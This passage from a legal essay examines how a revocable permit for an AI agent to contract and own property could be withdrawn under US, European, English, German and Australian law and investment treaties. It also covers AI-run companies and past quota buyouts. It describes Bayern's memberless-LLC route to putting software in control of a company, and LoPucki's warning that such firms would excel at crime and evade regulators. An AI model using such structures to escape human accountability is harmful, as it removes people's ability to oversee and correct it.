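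A state law that voided every contract an AI agent had made would be far more drastic. The lender would lose its right to repayment and could not restore it with a form, so the impairment would almost certainly be substantial. The state might still succeed at the second stage if the contracts themselves were dangerous, such as orders for pathogens. It would have more trouble showing that protecting the public required it to cancel an ordinary equipment loan. The Contracts Clause protects contracts only from later laws, so it would not prevent the state from banning new contracts or from providing in the original statute that an agent's contracts end with its permit. If contracts ended with the permit, though, a bank would probably charge more for the loan or refuse to make it.

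Congress can interfere with private contracts more freely than the states can, because a federal law that does so usually needs only a rational purpose, as in the black lung cases.

Disappointed customers might also sue the developer, particularly if the agent had made an expensive mistake before losing its permit. According to Kalantry, California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. That rule was written for AI systems without legal status, and a developer could argue that it should not be liable for an agent that the government had recognised as a separate party.

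### Companies run by AI

If an AI system runs a company, the company can sue in its own name, which avoids most of the uncertainty about the agent's own rights. Monsanto and the Milwaukee taxi firms could sue because companies count as legal persons and can own property, and they could still have sued if software had made their business decisions. If the example agent managed a company that owned the $2 million, the company would still own the money after the agent's permit was withdrawn, and it could appoint a human manager and continue operating.

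State bans on AI personhood leave this route largely open. AI Frontiers notes that they do not address whether non-persons can run a company. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the legal status of companies that operate through AI.

Argentina's government wants to go further and write such companies into law. In a *Financial Times* opinion article in June 2026, President Milei described companies with no human staff, whose AI agents or robots would decide for themselves how to handle unforeseen situations. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that giving AI too much power could make companies less accountable.

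The bill, as the news outlet CNA reported it in July, is more cautious than the article. An "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee it. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the results, and the company would be liable for damage its AI caused. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. The change may still be significant in Argentina, because current law there does not provide for a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista. *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (Convergencia Latina, 2026) reports that the government presented a reform of the companies law, apparently the same bill, to a Senate committee on 24 June. It was still a proposal in early July.

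Milei's supporters could answer Harari that the state can punish or shut down a company that misbehaves. This is true up to a point. A company has a registered name and assets that a court can reach, and under the bill it would also have a human administrator whom officials could question or fine. Argentina's existing companies law also handles closure better than the example permit does. A company in liquidation keeps its legal personality until its affairs are settled, so somebody would have authority to repay a lender.

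But shutting down a company does not shut down the AI system that ran it. The owners could install a copy in a new company the following week, unless a court also barred them from using it. A fine would have little effect on a company with few assets, and would influence the AI's behaviour only if the AI had been built to care about the company's money. The administrator might also be a weak safeguard if one person nominally supervised 500 companies. Shareholders and creditors would have the usual rights to contest a closure, and foreign shareholders might have claims under investment treaties.

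### Companies with nobody behind them

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that people could already put software in charge of an American company without any new law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. A founder sets up an LLC with an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a particular program decides, transfers assets to it, and then resigns as its only member. Bayern argues that the company still exists and that the program controls it in practice, although no law has recognised the program as a person.

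LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern answers that some states let the operating agreement override this rule. In another version, the founder sets up two LLCs and makes each a member of the other before resigning from both. Each company then has a member, so the rule does not apply.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes. He argued that legislators wrote them for businesses with human owners, and that courts should not read them as creating AI personhood by accident. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern's reading of the law but was alarmed by it. He argued the same year that companies without human controllers would do best at crime, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run ones. He also doubted that any one government could stop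 them, because authorities often don't know who controls a company, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another.

If Bayern is right, a legislature could spend years designing a revocable AI permit while AI agents acquired much the same powers through companies that cost a few hundred dollars to register. The legislature could close this gap by requiring every LLC to have a human somewhere in its chain of ownership. Existing companies might object that this was a taking, but most could comply by admitting a member. A company whose founder had deliberately left it without members might still have a company's right to a hearing before the state dissolved it. A court would then have to decide who, if anyone, owned the money left after its debts were paid.

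## How do other legal systems treat withdrawn licences?

In the United States, a claim for compensation often fails early because the court decides that a licence is not property. European courts usually accept that a licensed business has something worth protecting, then ask whether the government treated its owner fairly. Australian courts are closer to the American ones. Arbitrators under investment treaties can be more generous than American or European courts, but only to foreign investors.

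No court in these systems has ruled on an AI permit. To compare them, suppose each country had issued its own version of the example permit, with the same three-year term and conditions, and the agent had the same holdings.

### Licences under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the UK. Article 1 of its first Protocol, which nearly all of them have accepted, protects the "possessions" of every "natural or legal person". A state may deprive people of their possessions in the public interest, normally with compensation, or control how they use them, often without it. In both cases the state must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on the person affected.

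The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989) was about Le Cardinal, a restaurant in Helsingborg. Tax inspectors found that another company with the same owner had failed to account for about 93,000 crowns of alcohol sales there. The county board gave the restaurant a warning in January 1983, then renewed its alcohol licence a week later and extended its hours. In May a criminal court acquitted the owner. In July a national board overruled the county, which then revoked the licence with immediate effect. The company said it had to close the restaurant the next day.

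Sweden argued that an alcohol licence was not a possession. The Court replied that the restaurant's economic interests were possessions and that they depended on the licence. But it treated the revocation as control of the use of property, because the company still had its lease and equipment, which it later sold. The burden was heavy, but the Court thought it fair given Sweden's long-standing policy of limiting drinking. The company did win under Article 6, because no Swedish court could review the revocation, which violated its right to a hearing. It recovered 60,000 crowns for legal costs and nothing for its claimed losses of almost 4 million.

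The timing of an investment can matter as much in Europe as it did for Monsanto in America. Anders and Maria Fredin owned a gravel pit south of Stockholm, with a 1963 permit that allowed up to 30 years of digging. In 1973 Sweden changed the law to let officials revoke such permits without compensation after ten more years. The Fredins began to invest in 1980 and spent about 2.25 million kronor, including a million on a quay. Officials approved the quay but said they were not taking a position on the pit's future. In 1984 they gave the couple three years to close the pit, and later extended the deadline by 11 months.

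The Fredins estimated their loss at 28 million kronor or more. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of their property rights in *Case of Fredin v. Sweden (No. 1)* (1991). The couple had made their investment seven years after the law changed, nobody had assured them that they could carry on, and they had been given time to wind down. As in the restaurant case, Sweden had violated Article 6 by offering no access to a court, for which the Fredins received 10,000 kronor and some of their costs.

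A reservation clause could therefore work under the Convention even if a legislature added it after issuing the permits, as long as people had fair warning before they spent their money. It would be less effective against the example agent, which had already bought its equipment and computing time.

### Withdrawals that went too far

Megadat.com was Moldova's largest internet provider. In 2002 it moved its headquarters from one of its offices to another and told the tax authorities, but it did not ask the telecoms regulator to change the address on its licences. The following September the regulator wrote to 91 companies that had not reported a change of address or had not paid a fee, and gave them ten days to put things right. Megadat complied. The regulator asked Megadat a further question on a Friday and declared its licences invalid on the Monday, although it merely suspended the licences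 of 59 companies that had ignored the letter.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008) found a violation. The regulator already knew Megadat's new address, and Moldova could not point to any harm caused by the company's failure to report it. Megadat had to close within months, although the regulator's letter had led it to believe that it could continue if it complied. The regulator made its decision without hearing the company's side, and the Moldovan courts never weighed the penalty against the breach.

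Megadat won its case but received far less than the €12.5 million or so it claimed, which was based on a business plan for digital television and faster internet. In *Case of Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the government's offer of €120,000, plus €10,000 for costs. The company's net profit in 2003 had been about €203,000, and the Court held that the Convention did not protect income from plans the company had never begun to carry out. The example agent has earned $900,000 in 18 months, so its forecast for the next 18 would be more convincing than Megadat's. But its claim would be weaker if it depended on reaching the next stage of the scheme.

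A court can reach the opposite result when the procedure is better and the breach more serious. In *Case of NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation where a television channel had lost its licence after repeatedly breaking rules on political balance in its news.

Ending a whole category of licences can also create legal problems. Hungary took tobacco sales away from ordinary shops and gave them to a limited number of concession holders. A family grocer lost his licence and about a third of his turnover, and eventually closed the business. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him in Vékony v Hungary (2015), partly because the transition was too short and he had no effective way to challenge the decision. An American legislature that repealed an AI scheme would owe nobody an individual hearing, but a European one would be wise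 to provide a realistic transition and a way for a permit-holder to argue that the change hit it unusually hard.

### When a limit costs as much as a ban

Mr Mott had caught salmon in the Severn Estuary since 1975 using a rank of 650 conical baskets. He said that he caught about 600 fish a year, worth £100 each, and that fishing was his full-time job. He held a lease of the fishery but also needed an annual licence from the Environment Agency. The agency had sometimes paid him and his fellow tenant not to fish, including £30,000 for the 2010 season. Then Parliament gave the agency the power to limit catches, and it limited his to 30 salmon in 2012 and to 23 and 24 in the next two years.

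The agency had based the limit on what the least productive of these fisheries caught. Some of the others were hobbies with 50 baskets or fewer, so a limit that barely affected their owners put Mott out of business. In *R v Environment Agency* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the agency could protect the salmon but had to compensate him. The limit had removed at least 95 per cent of the benefit of his right, and the agency had not considered his livelihood. Lord Carnwath didn't think it mattered much whether this was called control or deprivation. He stressed that the case was exceptional and that people affected by environmental controls should not generally expect compensation.

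Suppose a regulator kept all AI permits in force but lowered the limit on holdings from $5 million to $100,000, because that was what the smallest agent held. The example agent would have to get rid of 95 per cent of its cash, while the smallest would lose nothing. A court could treat the new limit much as the UK Supreme Court treated Mott's, even though no permit had ended. The regulator would have a better defence if it had considered the large agents separately, because the Supreme Court said that judges should give weight to an authority's own assessment of fairness if it has made one.

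### Promises by English public bodies

English law also protects people who have relied on a clear promise from a public body, whether or not they hold a property right. This protection is called legitimate expectation. According to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, a road accident had left Ms Coughlan very severely disabled. Her health authority moved her and seven other patients to a new unit, Mardon House, and assured them that it would be their home for life. The authority later decided to close it.

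The Court of Appeal held in 1999 that the authority could not break its promise. If a public body has created an expectation of this kind, the court itself weighs fairness to the individual against the public interest the body relies on to justify changing its policy. The court considered it important that the promise was explicit, that the authority had made it to only a few people, and that keeping it would mainly cost money.

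There is disagreement about how often such claims should succeed. *Stuck at a Crossroad* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, argues that the doctrine is not hopelessly unclear and that one can identify a core case in which a claimant will win.

If an English regulator wrote to the example agent that its permit would definitely run for three years, the agent could ask a court to hold the regulator to that promise. A general statement that the government supports AI enterprise would not be enough. No official's promise could stop Parliament from repealing the scheme, because English courts cannot strike down a statute. An American court would rarely hold a federal agency to an official's word, and the welder who followed an official's bad advice about his earnings lost his case.

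### Revoking a permit in Germany

Germany has written much of this into its Administrative Procedure Act. Section 48 covers permits that were unlawful when issued, and section 49 covers lawful ones.

An authority may withdraw an unlawful permit, even retrospectively. If the holder reasonably relied on it, the authority must normally compensate them for the resulting loss. They lose this protection if they obtained the permit by deception or bribery, gave materially wrong or incomplete information, or should obviously have known it was unlawful. So if a regulator misread a safety test and issued the example permit by mistake, the agent might recover what it had spent, but it would probably recover nothing if its developer had falsified the test.

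A lawful permit is harder to take back. Under section 49 the authority may revoke it only for the future, and only in one of five situations:

1. A statute allows revocation, or the authority reserved the power to revoke in the permit itself.
2. The holder has not fulfilled an obligation attached to the permit.
3. The facts have changed so that the authority could now refuse the permit, and keeping it would endanger the public interest.
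4. The law has changed in that way, keeping the permit would endanger the public interest, and the holder has not yet made use of it.
5. Revocation is necessary to prevent or remove serious harm to the common good.

In the last three situations, but not the first two, the authority must compensate the holder for losses suffered through justified reliance on the permit. The wording of the permit can therefore determine who bears the loss.

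German authorities can't put that sentence in every permit, though. If the statute entitles an applicant to a permit, the authority may generally add a reservation only if a law allows it or if it helps ensure that the applicant meets the legal requirements. Even with a valid reservation, the authority needs a proper reason to revoke the permit, connected with the purpose of the statute, and must act proportionately. It must also act within a year of learning the facts that justify revocation.

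A German regulator could not revoke the example permit merely because it regretted issuing it, unless the permit reserved that right. The fourth ground would not apply either, because the agent has been trading for 18 months. If AI fraud had become so common that the third or fifth ground applied, the regulator could revoke the permit and compensate the agent for wasted spending, such as the loss on equipment it had to sell cheaply, but not for the $900,000 it had hoped to earn.

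The agent could gain some extra time by challenging the revocation in court. In Germany, a legal challenge normally suspends a revocation until the dispute is over, unless the authority orders immediate enforcement and gives written reasons. A legislature worried about dangerous agents could make immediate enforcement the rule.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

These sections limit officials but not the legislature. Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations shows what the constitution requires when parliament reverses its policy, as it did twice in that case.

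The power companies originally held operating licences with no end date. In 2002, after negotiations with them, parliament allotted each station a fixed amount of electricity it could still generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. In late 2010 a new government increased these amounts enough to keep the stations running for another 12 years on average. The Fukushima disaster in Japan happened three months after that law took effect. In the summer of 2011 parliament cancelled the increases and set a closing date for every station, the last at the end of 2022.

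E.ON, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it. The judges held that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything. They regarded the power stations as constitutional property, but not the operating licences in their own right. But a law that restricts the use of property can be disproportionate unless it provides compensation, and the judges found that this one was disproportionate in two respects.

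The first concerned the electricity allotted in 2002, some of which RWE and Vattenfall could not generate in their own stations before the new closing dates. This allotment deserved particular protection because it came from a compromise in which the companies had accepted an end to nuclear power. The second concerned money that the extension had encouraged companies to invest in their stations between October 2010 and March 2011. Parliament could take back the extension itself without paying for the profits it would have brought, because those profits came from a political decision and the companies had done nothing to earn them.

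Parliament's first attempt to provide compensation failed, and the Court told it in 2020 to try again. In March 2021 the government and the companies settled for about €2.43 billion:

| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

Most of this was for electricity that the companies could no longer generate. Only about €142.5 million was for wasted investments.

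An AI scheme that grows in stages could end up in the same position. Suppose a legislature raised the example agent's limit from $5 million to $50 million, then reversed this five months later after a scandal. Under the German reasoning, the legislature would owe nothing for the deals the agent could have made with the larger limit, but it might have to pay for specialised servers the agent bought during those five months. If the original three-year term had been part of a bargain, for example in return for giving regulators the agent's weights, cutting that term short would be harder than reversing the later increase.

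### Rights created by statute in Australia

Australia's constitution lets the federal Parliament acquire property only "on just terms", which usually means paying for it. Many claims about licences have failed because the right was always open to change, having been created by statute, or because nobody gained from its loss, so there was no acquisition.

In Health Insurance Commission v Peverill (1994), a pathologist's patients had assigned him their claims to Medicare benefits. He disputed the commission's rate for a blood test and won in the Federal Court. Parliament then reduced the rate retrospectively. The High Court held that this was not an acquisition of property that required just terms. Several judges reasoned that a right to payment from public funds, with no basis outside a statute, is "inherently susceptible of variation".

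The Court applied similar reasoning to a permit in Commonwealth v WMC Resources (1998). WMC had an interest in a federal permit to explore for petroleum under the Timor Sea. Australia then agreed with Indonesia to share part of the seabed, and Parliament cancelled the permit for that part. The Court held, by four votes to two, that Parliament did not have to compensate WMC. The permit existed only because of a statute, and the federal government had not owned the seabed, so cancelling the permit did not return any property to it.

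In ICM Agriculture v Commonwealth (2009), farmers challenged New South Wales's replacement of their groundwater licences with new ones that cut their entitlements by up to about 70 per cent. They had been able to sell the old licences and borrow against them. The state offered payments, which the farmers considered too low. The High Court rejected their claim by six votes to one, because the state already controlled the groundwater and gained no new property by allowing less of it to be pumped.

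The result can be different if the government gains something when the right ends. In Newcrest Mining v Commonwealth (1997), the federal government extended Kakadu National Park over land where a company held mining leases, which ended the company's right to mine. The High Court held that this was an acquisition, because the government's interest in the land was now free of the company's rights.

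The wording of the statute matters too. In *Attorney-General for the Northern Territory v Chaffey*, the Northern Territory had removed employers' pension contributions from the definition of pay used to calculate injured workers' compensation. The High Court found no acquisition of property, because the statute had only ever entitled workers to whatever compensation it prescribed at the time. But the judges did not accept that every statutory right is open to change merely because a statute created it.

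The example agent's power to make contracts would clearly have no basis outside a statute, and ending it would give the government nothing. An Australian court would therefore probably find no acquisition, whether or not the statute had a reservation clause. A court would be more likely to find one if the government took the $2 million, because the agent earned it under ordinary contracts and the government would gain all of it. This protection applies to federal and territory laws. The six states have no equivalent in their own constitutions, so a state that issued its own AI permits could in principle take the money without paying compensation.

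### Foreign shareholders and investment treaties

Governments have signed thousands of treaties that protect each other's investors. Under most of them, a foreign investor can bring a claim against the host government before a panel of arbitrators without first suing in that country's courts.

Tecmed v Mexico (2003) concerned a hazardous waste landfill near Hermosillo that a Spanish company had bought in 1996. Its Mexican subsidiary ran the site under a permit that it had to renew every year. In 1998 the authorities refused to renew the permit, citing breaches such as exceeding the limits for one of the waste cells, and the landfill had to close. But the environmental inspectors had considered the breaches minor, and the tribunal concluded that the real reason was local opposition to the site. The company had already agreed to move if it could keep operating until a new site was ready.

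The tribunal borrowed the proportionality test from the European Court of Human Rights. It held that closing the landfill was an expropriation, because the site could not be used for anything else and no emergency justified such a heavy loss. Tecmed had claimed $52 million and received about $5.5 million plus interest. The permit had expired on its own terms, so issuing a short-term permit does not always protect a government that refuses to renew it.

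Other tribunals have been more cautious about finding expropriation. In Methanex v United States (2005), a Canadian company that made an ingredient of a petrol additive challenged California's ban on the additive. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose is normally not an expropriation, unless the government had given the investor specific commitments. Many newer treaties contain similar wording.

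Argentina's proposed automated companies would have owners, who could lose money if the companies' new legal status were withdrawn. Suppose a Spanish fund paid $4 million for 40 per cent of one, and Argentina later abolished the status. The fund could claim for the fall in the value of its shares, even though the company, not the fund, had lost the status. In CMS v Argentina, a tribunal let an American company that owned just under 30 per cent of a gas transporter claim in its own right, and in 2005 awarded it about $133 million.

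The fund's chances of winning would depend largely on what remained of the company. If the company could hire a few managers and continue, its value might fall by a quarter, a loss that tribunals rarely treat as expropriation. The fund could still argue that Argentina had broken its duty of fair and equitable treatment, particularly if a minister had promised that the status would last ten years. If Argentina ordered the company to close and delete its AI system, the fund's position would be much closer to Tecmed's.

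An Argentine who held the other 60 per cent would normally have to rely on Argentine law, while the Spanish fund could go to arbitration over the same decision. Vattenfall had this advantage in Germany, where it brought a treaty claim for about €4.7 billion alongside its constitutional case and dropped the claim as part of the settlement.

The example agent has no shareholders, but a foreign bank might bring a claim over its $400,000 loan, since many treaties treat a loan as an investment. Arbitration often costs each side millions of dollars, so the bank would be unlikely to bring a claim unless it had lent to hundreds of agents.

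### The example permit in each system

The table assumes that the government has changed its mind after 18 months, and that the agent has broken no condition and may keep its holdings. It also assumes that the agent, or a shareholder under a treaty, can bring a claim. The answers are inferences from the cases above.

| System | Is withdrawal allowed? | Is payment due? | What wording would change the answer? |
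|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention | Yes, if it has a basis in law and the burden is fair | Probably not, given reasonable notice | A guarantee of three full years would help the agent; an early warning that permits may end would help the government |
| English legitimate expectation | Yes, by statute; a regulator that had made a clear promise would need a strong reason | Usually not, because the court would cancel the decision instead | "No official may promise that a permit will continue" |
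| German administrative law | Not without one of the five grounds | For wasted spending, if the third, fourth or fifth ground applies | "The authority may revoke this permit" |
| Australian constitution | Yes, by federal statute | Probably not | A promise of compensation in the statute |
| Investment treaties | Yes | To a foreign shareholder who has lost nearly everything, or to whom the government broke a specific promise | An exception in the treaty for regulation in the public interest |

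If a government also took the $2 million, it would probably have to pay compensation under all of these systems except in the Australian states and under the English doctrine, which does not deal with compensation.

### Where lack of personhood would end the case

An AI agent that lost its licence would have the least chance of success under an investment treaty. These treaties protect citizens and companies of one treaty country that invest in another, and an AI agent is not a citizen of any country. Some treaties define a company broadly enough to include any entity set up under a treaty country's law, so an agent registered in one country and trading in another might try to qualify as a company. If it failed, the arbitrators would have no power to hear its claim, whatever the host government had done.

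The property clause in Australia's constitution covers acquisitions from "any State or person". If the agent was not a person, the clause would not protect it, although the lender could still complain about losing its security.

Under the European Convention, a "legal person" might include an agent to which national law had given legal capacity. Such an agent should apply to the Court before its capacity ends. Russia liquidated the oil company Yukos while its case was pending, but the Court continued to hear the case because otherwise governments could escape claims by dissolving the companies that brought them. In 2014 the Court ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to the company's shareholders. An agent with no shareholders could perhaps name a trust to receive any award.

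Germany's constitution extends basic rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of each right allows. The Constitutional Court has often justified this by pointing to the humans behind a company, and the example agent has none. The court made an exception for Vattenfall's German subsidiary, which would not normally have had such rights because it belonged to the Swedish state, but it relied on European Union rules about freedom to do business across borders. The agent would do better under sections 48 and 49, which protect whoever benefits from a permit, though it would still need the capacity to take part in the proceedings.

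Legitimate expectation has the least demanding standing requirement, because an English court asks whether the claimant has a sufficient interest in the decision. If the regulator had made its promise to the developer as well, the developer could challenge the withdrawal in its own name.

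## What happened when governments withdrew valuable entitlements?

In most of the legal systems compared above, a government that drafts its permits carefully can end them without paying compensation, but governments have often paid anyway. In 2002 Congress ended a quota system for peanuts and gave the quota owners about $1.3 billion. Three years later a federal court held that the Constitution had not required compensation.

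Other people have lost valuable permissions without compensation. Whether governments pay compensation seems to depend partly on law and partly on how many people had paid for the entitlement or built a business around it.

### Why a revocable entitlement can become hard to revoke

The best-known explanation is economic. Tullock argued in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) that a government privilege mostly benefits the people who hold it when it starts. Its price then rises until newcomers earn no more than they would elsewhere.

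Suppose a city limits the number of market stalls, and a stall licence brings in $10,000 a year more than the trader could otherwise earn. A buyer who wants a 10 per cent return will pay about $100,000 for the licence. The first holder, who got it free, can sell it and keep the $100,000. The buyer makes only an ordinary return, but loses the whole $100,000 if the city lifts the limit. Carden and Moore (2025), in *The transitional gains trap*, use this idea to explain why people fight to keep privileges that no longer make them better off than anyone else.

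Three other things can make withdrawal harder. Holders organise, because each has a lot to lose while each member of the public would gain very little. Other people come to rely on the entitlement, for example by lending against it or taking jobs that depend on it. And a repeal has to get past every veto point, meaning every person or body that can block it, such as each chamber of a legislature. The original grant had to pass the same veto points, so they contribute to a legal ratchet only because more people have a reason to block a repeal than had a reason to block the grant.

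The example permit does not let the agent sell it, so the permit would have no price of its own. But the price of a contract for a share of the agent's profits could reflect how long investors expected the permit to last. At the agent's earlier rate of profit, the developer's contract for 20 per cent of the profits would bring in $120,000 a year. An investor who believed that the permit would end on schedule would pay at most $180,000 for the remaining 18 months. An investor who wanted a 10 per cent return and expected the government to keep renewing the permit might pay $1.2 million. If such contracts sold for close to the higher figure, investors would have stopped believing that the permits were temporary, and each of them could lose about $1 million if the scheme ended.

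### American peanut quotas

In 1941 Congress began to limit peanut growing to keep prices steady. By the late 1990s a quota let its owner sell a fixed amount of peanuts for food in the United States with a guaranteed price of $610 a ton. In 2001 the guaranteed price for other peanuts was $132 a ton. Owners could sell their quotas or lease them to other farmers, and courts in the peanut states dealt with quotas in divorces and bankruptcies.

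The peanut quota system ended after more than 60 years, partly because imports were already threatening the quotas' value. Until 1994, import limits kept foreign peanuts well below 1 per cent of American consumption. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009), in *The Post-Buyout Experience*, explain that new trade agreements then began to open the market and tariffs on Mexican peanuts were due to end. Imports reached about 6 per cent of domestic use by 2001. Quota owners could expect smaller quotas or lower guaranteed prices even if Congress left the law alone, so many growers became more willing to accept a change.

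Congress paid owners 55 cents for each pound of quota. The Congressional Research Service's *Comparing Quota Buyout Payments for Peanuts and Tobacco* (2003) compared this with what owners had earned by leasing their quotas. At 5 per cent interest, 55 cents produces about 2.8 cents a year, while the average rent from 1995 to 2001 was 3.7 cents. On that measure, the payment replaced about 74 per cent of the lost income. Peanut farmers also became eligible for new subsidies, which the Department of Agriculture expected to cost about $376 million a year, so Congress spent more than the $1.3 billion to end the quotas.

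Four people who had leased out their peanut quotas sued for more compensation. The trial court held that a quota was not property. The Federal Circuit disagreed in *Members of the Peanut Quota Holders Association, Inc. v. United States* (2005), because owners could transfer their quotas and issuing more quotas did not reduce the value of existing ones. Fishing permits are different because each new one adds a competitor.

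But the owners still lost, because a government programme had created the whole value of the quotas and nothing in the statute indicated that Congress could not change the programme. The judges compared quotas to food stamps. Stealing food stamps is theft of property, but the government can end the food stamp programme without compensating people who expected to receive more.

The owners also argued that Congress had promised them all seven years when it passed the quota rules in 1996 for the crops of 1996 to 2002. Congress abolished the rules before the 2002 crop. The court replied that the end date showed only that Congress meant the support to be temporary. This weakens the argument the example agent might make that its three-year term is a promise. The agent could respond that a term in an individual permit differs from an end date for a whole programme, but a court that followed this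 reasoning would probably want a more explicit promise.

Congress did not know in 2002 how the court would rule, so it may have paid partly to avoid a lawsuit it could lose. This risk probably doesn't explain the whole payment, because courts had already rejected similar claims about other government benefits.

### Tobacco quotas and the price of a precedent

Tobacco had a similar system, and far more people had a stake in it. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2003 that about 416,000 people owned tobacco quotas, of whom 335,000 did not grow the crop. Some had inherited their quotas, and others had kept them after they stopped farming. For these non-growers, a quota was mainly a source of rent, which a repeal would end.

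Bills in Congress that year proposed to pay owners $8 a pound and active growers another $4, at a total cost of about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service used the peanut payments as a precedent when it assessed the tobacco proposals. The final law, passed in 2004, gave owners $7 a pound and growers $3, spread over ten years, for a total of $9.6 billion. The money came from charges on tobacco manufacturers and importers, whereas taxpayers had paid for the peanut buyout.

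A government that compensates one group when the law doesn't clearly require it may find it harder to refuse the next. If Congress compensated the developers and lenders behind the first 50 AI permits it ended, those behind the next 5,000 would expect the same.

Tobacco also shows that people who have organised their businesses around an entitlement do not always defend it. As demand for American tobacco fell, the government cut the quotas for the two main types by 54 and 47 per cent between 1996 and 2004. Growers who had paid for barns and machinery bid against each other to rent the remaining quota. The average rent for flue-cured tobacco, one of the two types, rose from 37 cents a pound in 1997 to 59 cents in 2001. Higher rents made American tobacco even harder to sell abroad, and Dohlman and colleagues report that many growers came to support ending the programme. A farmer who rented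 most of his quota could lose the guaranteed price and still be better off, because he would no longer pay rent.

Businesses that deal with AI agents could split in the same way. If only a few agents held permits and charged high prices, their customers might welcome a repeal that let ordinary companies do the work for less.

The buyout payments did not prevent disruption. The number of tobacco farms fell by more than half in the year after the buyout, and the number of peanut farms fell by a third over several years, although the buyouts were not the only cause.

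### Taxi licences in Australia

In New South Wales, the cost of reform grew over time. According to Startup Daily, a technology news site, a taxi licence in the state once sold for more than A$400,000 and was worth A$367,000 in 2014. The state legalised ride-hailing services such as Uber in late 2015, and licence prices fell to around A$70,000 before the pandemic.

The government first offered a package of A$250 million, including A$20,000 for each licence, and described it in a speech to NSW Parliament (2016) as among the most generous in the world. A parliamentary committee later found the package insufficient and recommended that the state buy the licences back, according to NSW Parliament's *Upper House Committee Recommends Taxi Licence Buyback Scheme* (2020).

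In September 2022 the government offered A$100,000 for each Sydney licence, as part of a package worth A$645 million. Owners were dissatisfied with the offer. The New Daily (2022) reported that two months later the government raised it to A$150,000 and the total to A$905 million. Passengers would pay for the package through a charge of A$1.20 on every taxi or ride-hailing trip until 2030.

The A$150,000 payment was more generous to some owners than others, depending on when they had bought their licences. It was about 41 per cent of the 2014 price but more than double the price before the pandemic. The Greek Herald's *Taxi industry rejects NSW Government’s ‘final offer’ of $905 million assistance package* quotes a Mr Rogers, who wanted A$350,000 for each licence and said that some owners still had large loans against theirs. Such an owner could use the whole payment to reduce his debt and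 be left with no licence and no income. This is an example of Tullock's trap, because those who made the big gains might have sold their licences years earlier.

The NSW Nationals, then part of the governing coalition, called the package a final offer and said there would be no legislation if the industry rejected it, which gave the industry something close to a veto. Parliament later passed the package, which the NSW Nationals said would make the old perpetual licences worthless. The state then cancelled all remaining old licences from 1 August 2023, under the NSW Government's *Point to Point Transport (Taxis and Hire Vehicles) Amendment Act 2022* (2023).

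The state's constitution did not require it to pay, so most of the money is better understood as a payment to secure agreement, or as an attempt to be fair, than as a legal debt.

South Australia cancelled its perpetual metropolitan taxi licences from 8 December 2025 and tried to direct compensation towards small owners. The state government's *Metropolitan taxi licence cancellation payments* offers A$10,000 for each licence, and up to A$190,000 more for an owner's first. A driver with one licence could get up to A$200,000, while a company with ten could get at most A$290,000. A legislature ending AI permits could similarly pay more per permit to a person who had put her savings into one agent than to a fund that had invested in hundreds.

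### Withdrawals without payment

Some holders have received nothing, or at least nothing from the courts. The Federal Circuit described several of its earlier decisions in the peanut case:

- A fisherman named Conti had a permit to catch Atlantic swordfish. He could not sell it or keep others out of the fishery, and the government had kept the power to revoke it, so the court refused compensation.
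- The firearms importer Mitchell Arms made a contract under an import permit, and the government suspended the permit before the company could carry it out. The court refused compensation here as well.

These permits had few of the features that made quotas hard to end. No one had bought Conti's permit from him, and a single importer could not put as much pressure on Congress as 416,000 quota owners could.

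But a high price and an active market did not guarantee compensation either. Chicago taxi medallions sold for an average of $360,000. Their owners sued when the city let Uber compete, and lost. New South Wales made a similar change and chose to compensate owners. Its government told parliament in 2016 that many other places had given taxi owners much less help, or none, though it had an interest in making its own package look generous. Sulphur dioxide allowances also lost nearly all their value when the rules changed.

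Even a large buyout can leave out people who lose money indirectly. Tobacco growers in Pennsylvania and Maryland had never been part of the quota system, but they received payments under a separate settlement with cigarette companies. The 2004 law ended those payments, and these growers did not qualify for the buyout. After the repeal of the peanut system, some farmers' crop insurance valued their peanuts at 17.75 cents a pound instead of 31 cents. Iowa State CALT's *In re Peanut Crop Insurance Litigation* records that these farmers sued and lost.

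The cases above can't establish how often governments pay when they withdraw entitlements. Counting them would probably make payment look more common than it is, because a buyout leaves a budget, a statute and plenty of news reports, while an unpaid withdrawal may leave a record only if somebody sues.

The list is also biased in the opposite direction, because it includes only entitlements that lost their value or ended, and leaves out any that governments wanted to end but couldn't. Sugar and dairy had programmes similar to the one for peanuts, and both were still running in 2009. Perhaps their supporters were too strong, or Congress thought the programmes were useful. To estimate how often revocable entitlements become permanent, someone would have to follow a set of entitlements from their creation, including those that nobody tried to withdraw.

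### The "point of no return"

Salib and Goldstein think the best argument against giving AI systems rights too early is that people might be unable to agree to take the rights away. Rights to make contracts and own property would change AI systems' position in court, make them independent participants in everyday life, and change society around them.

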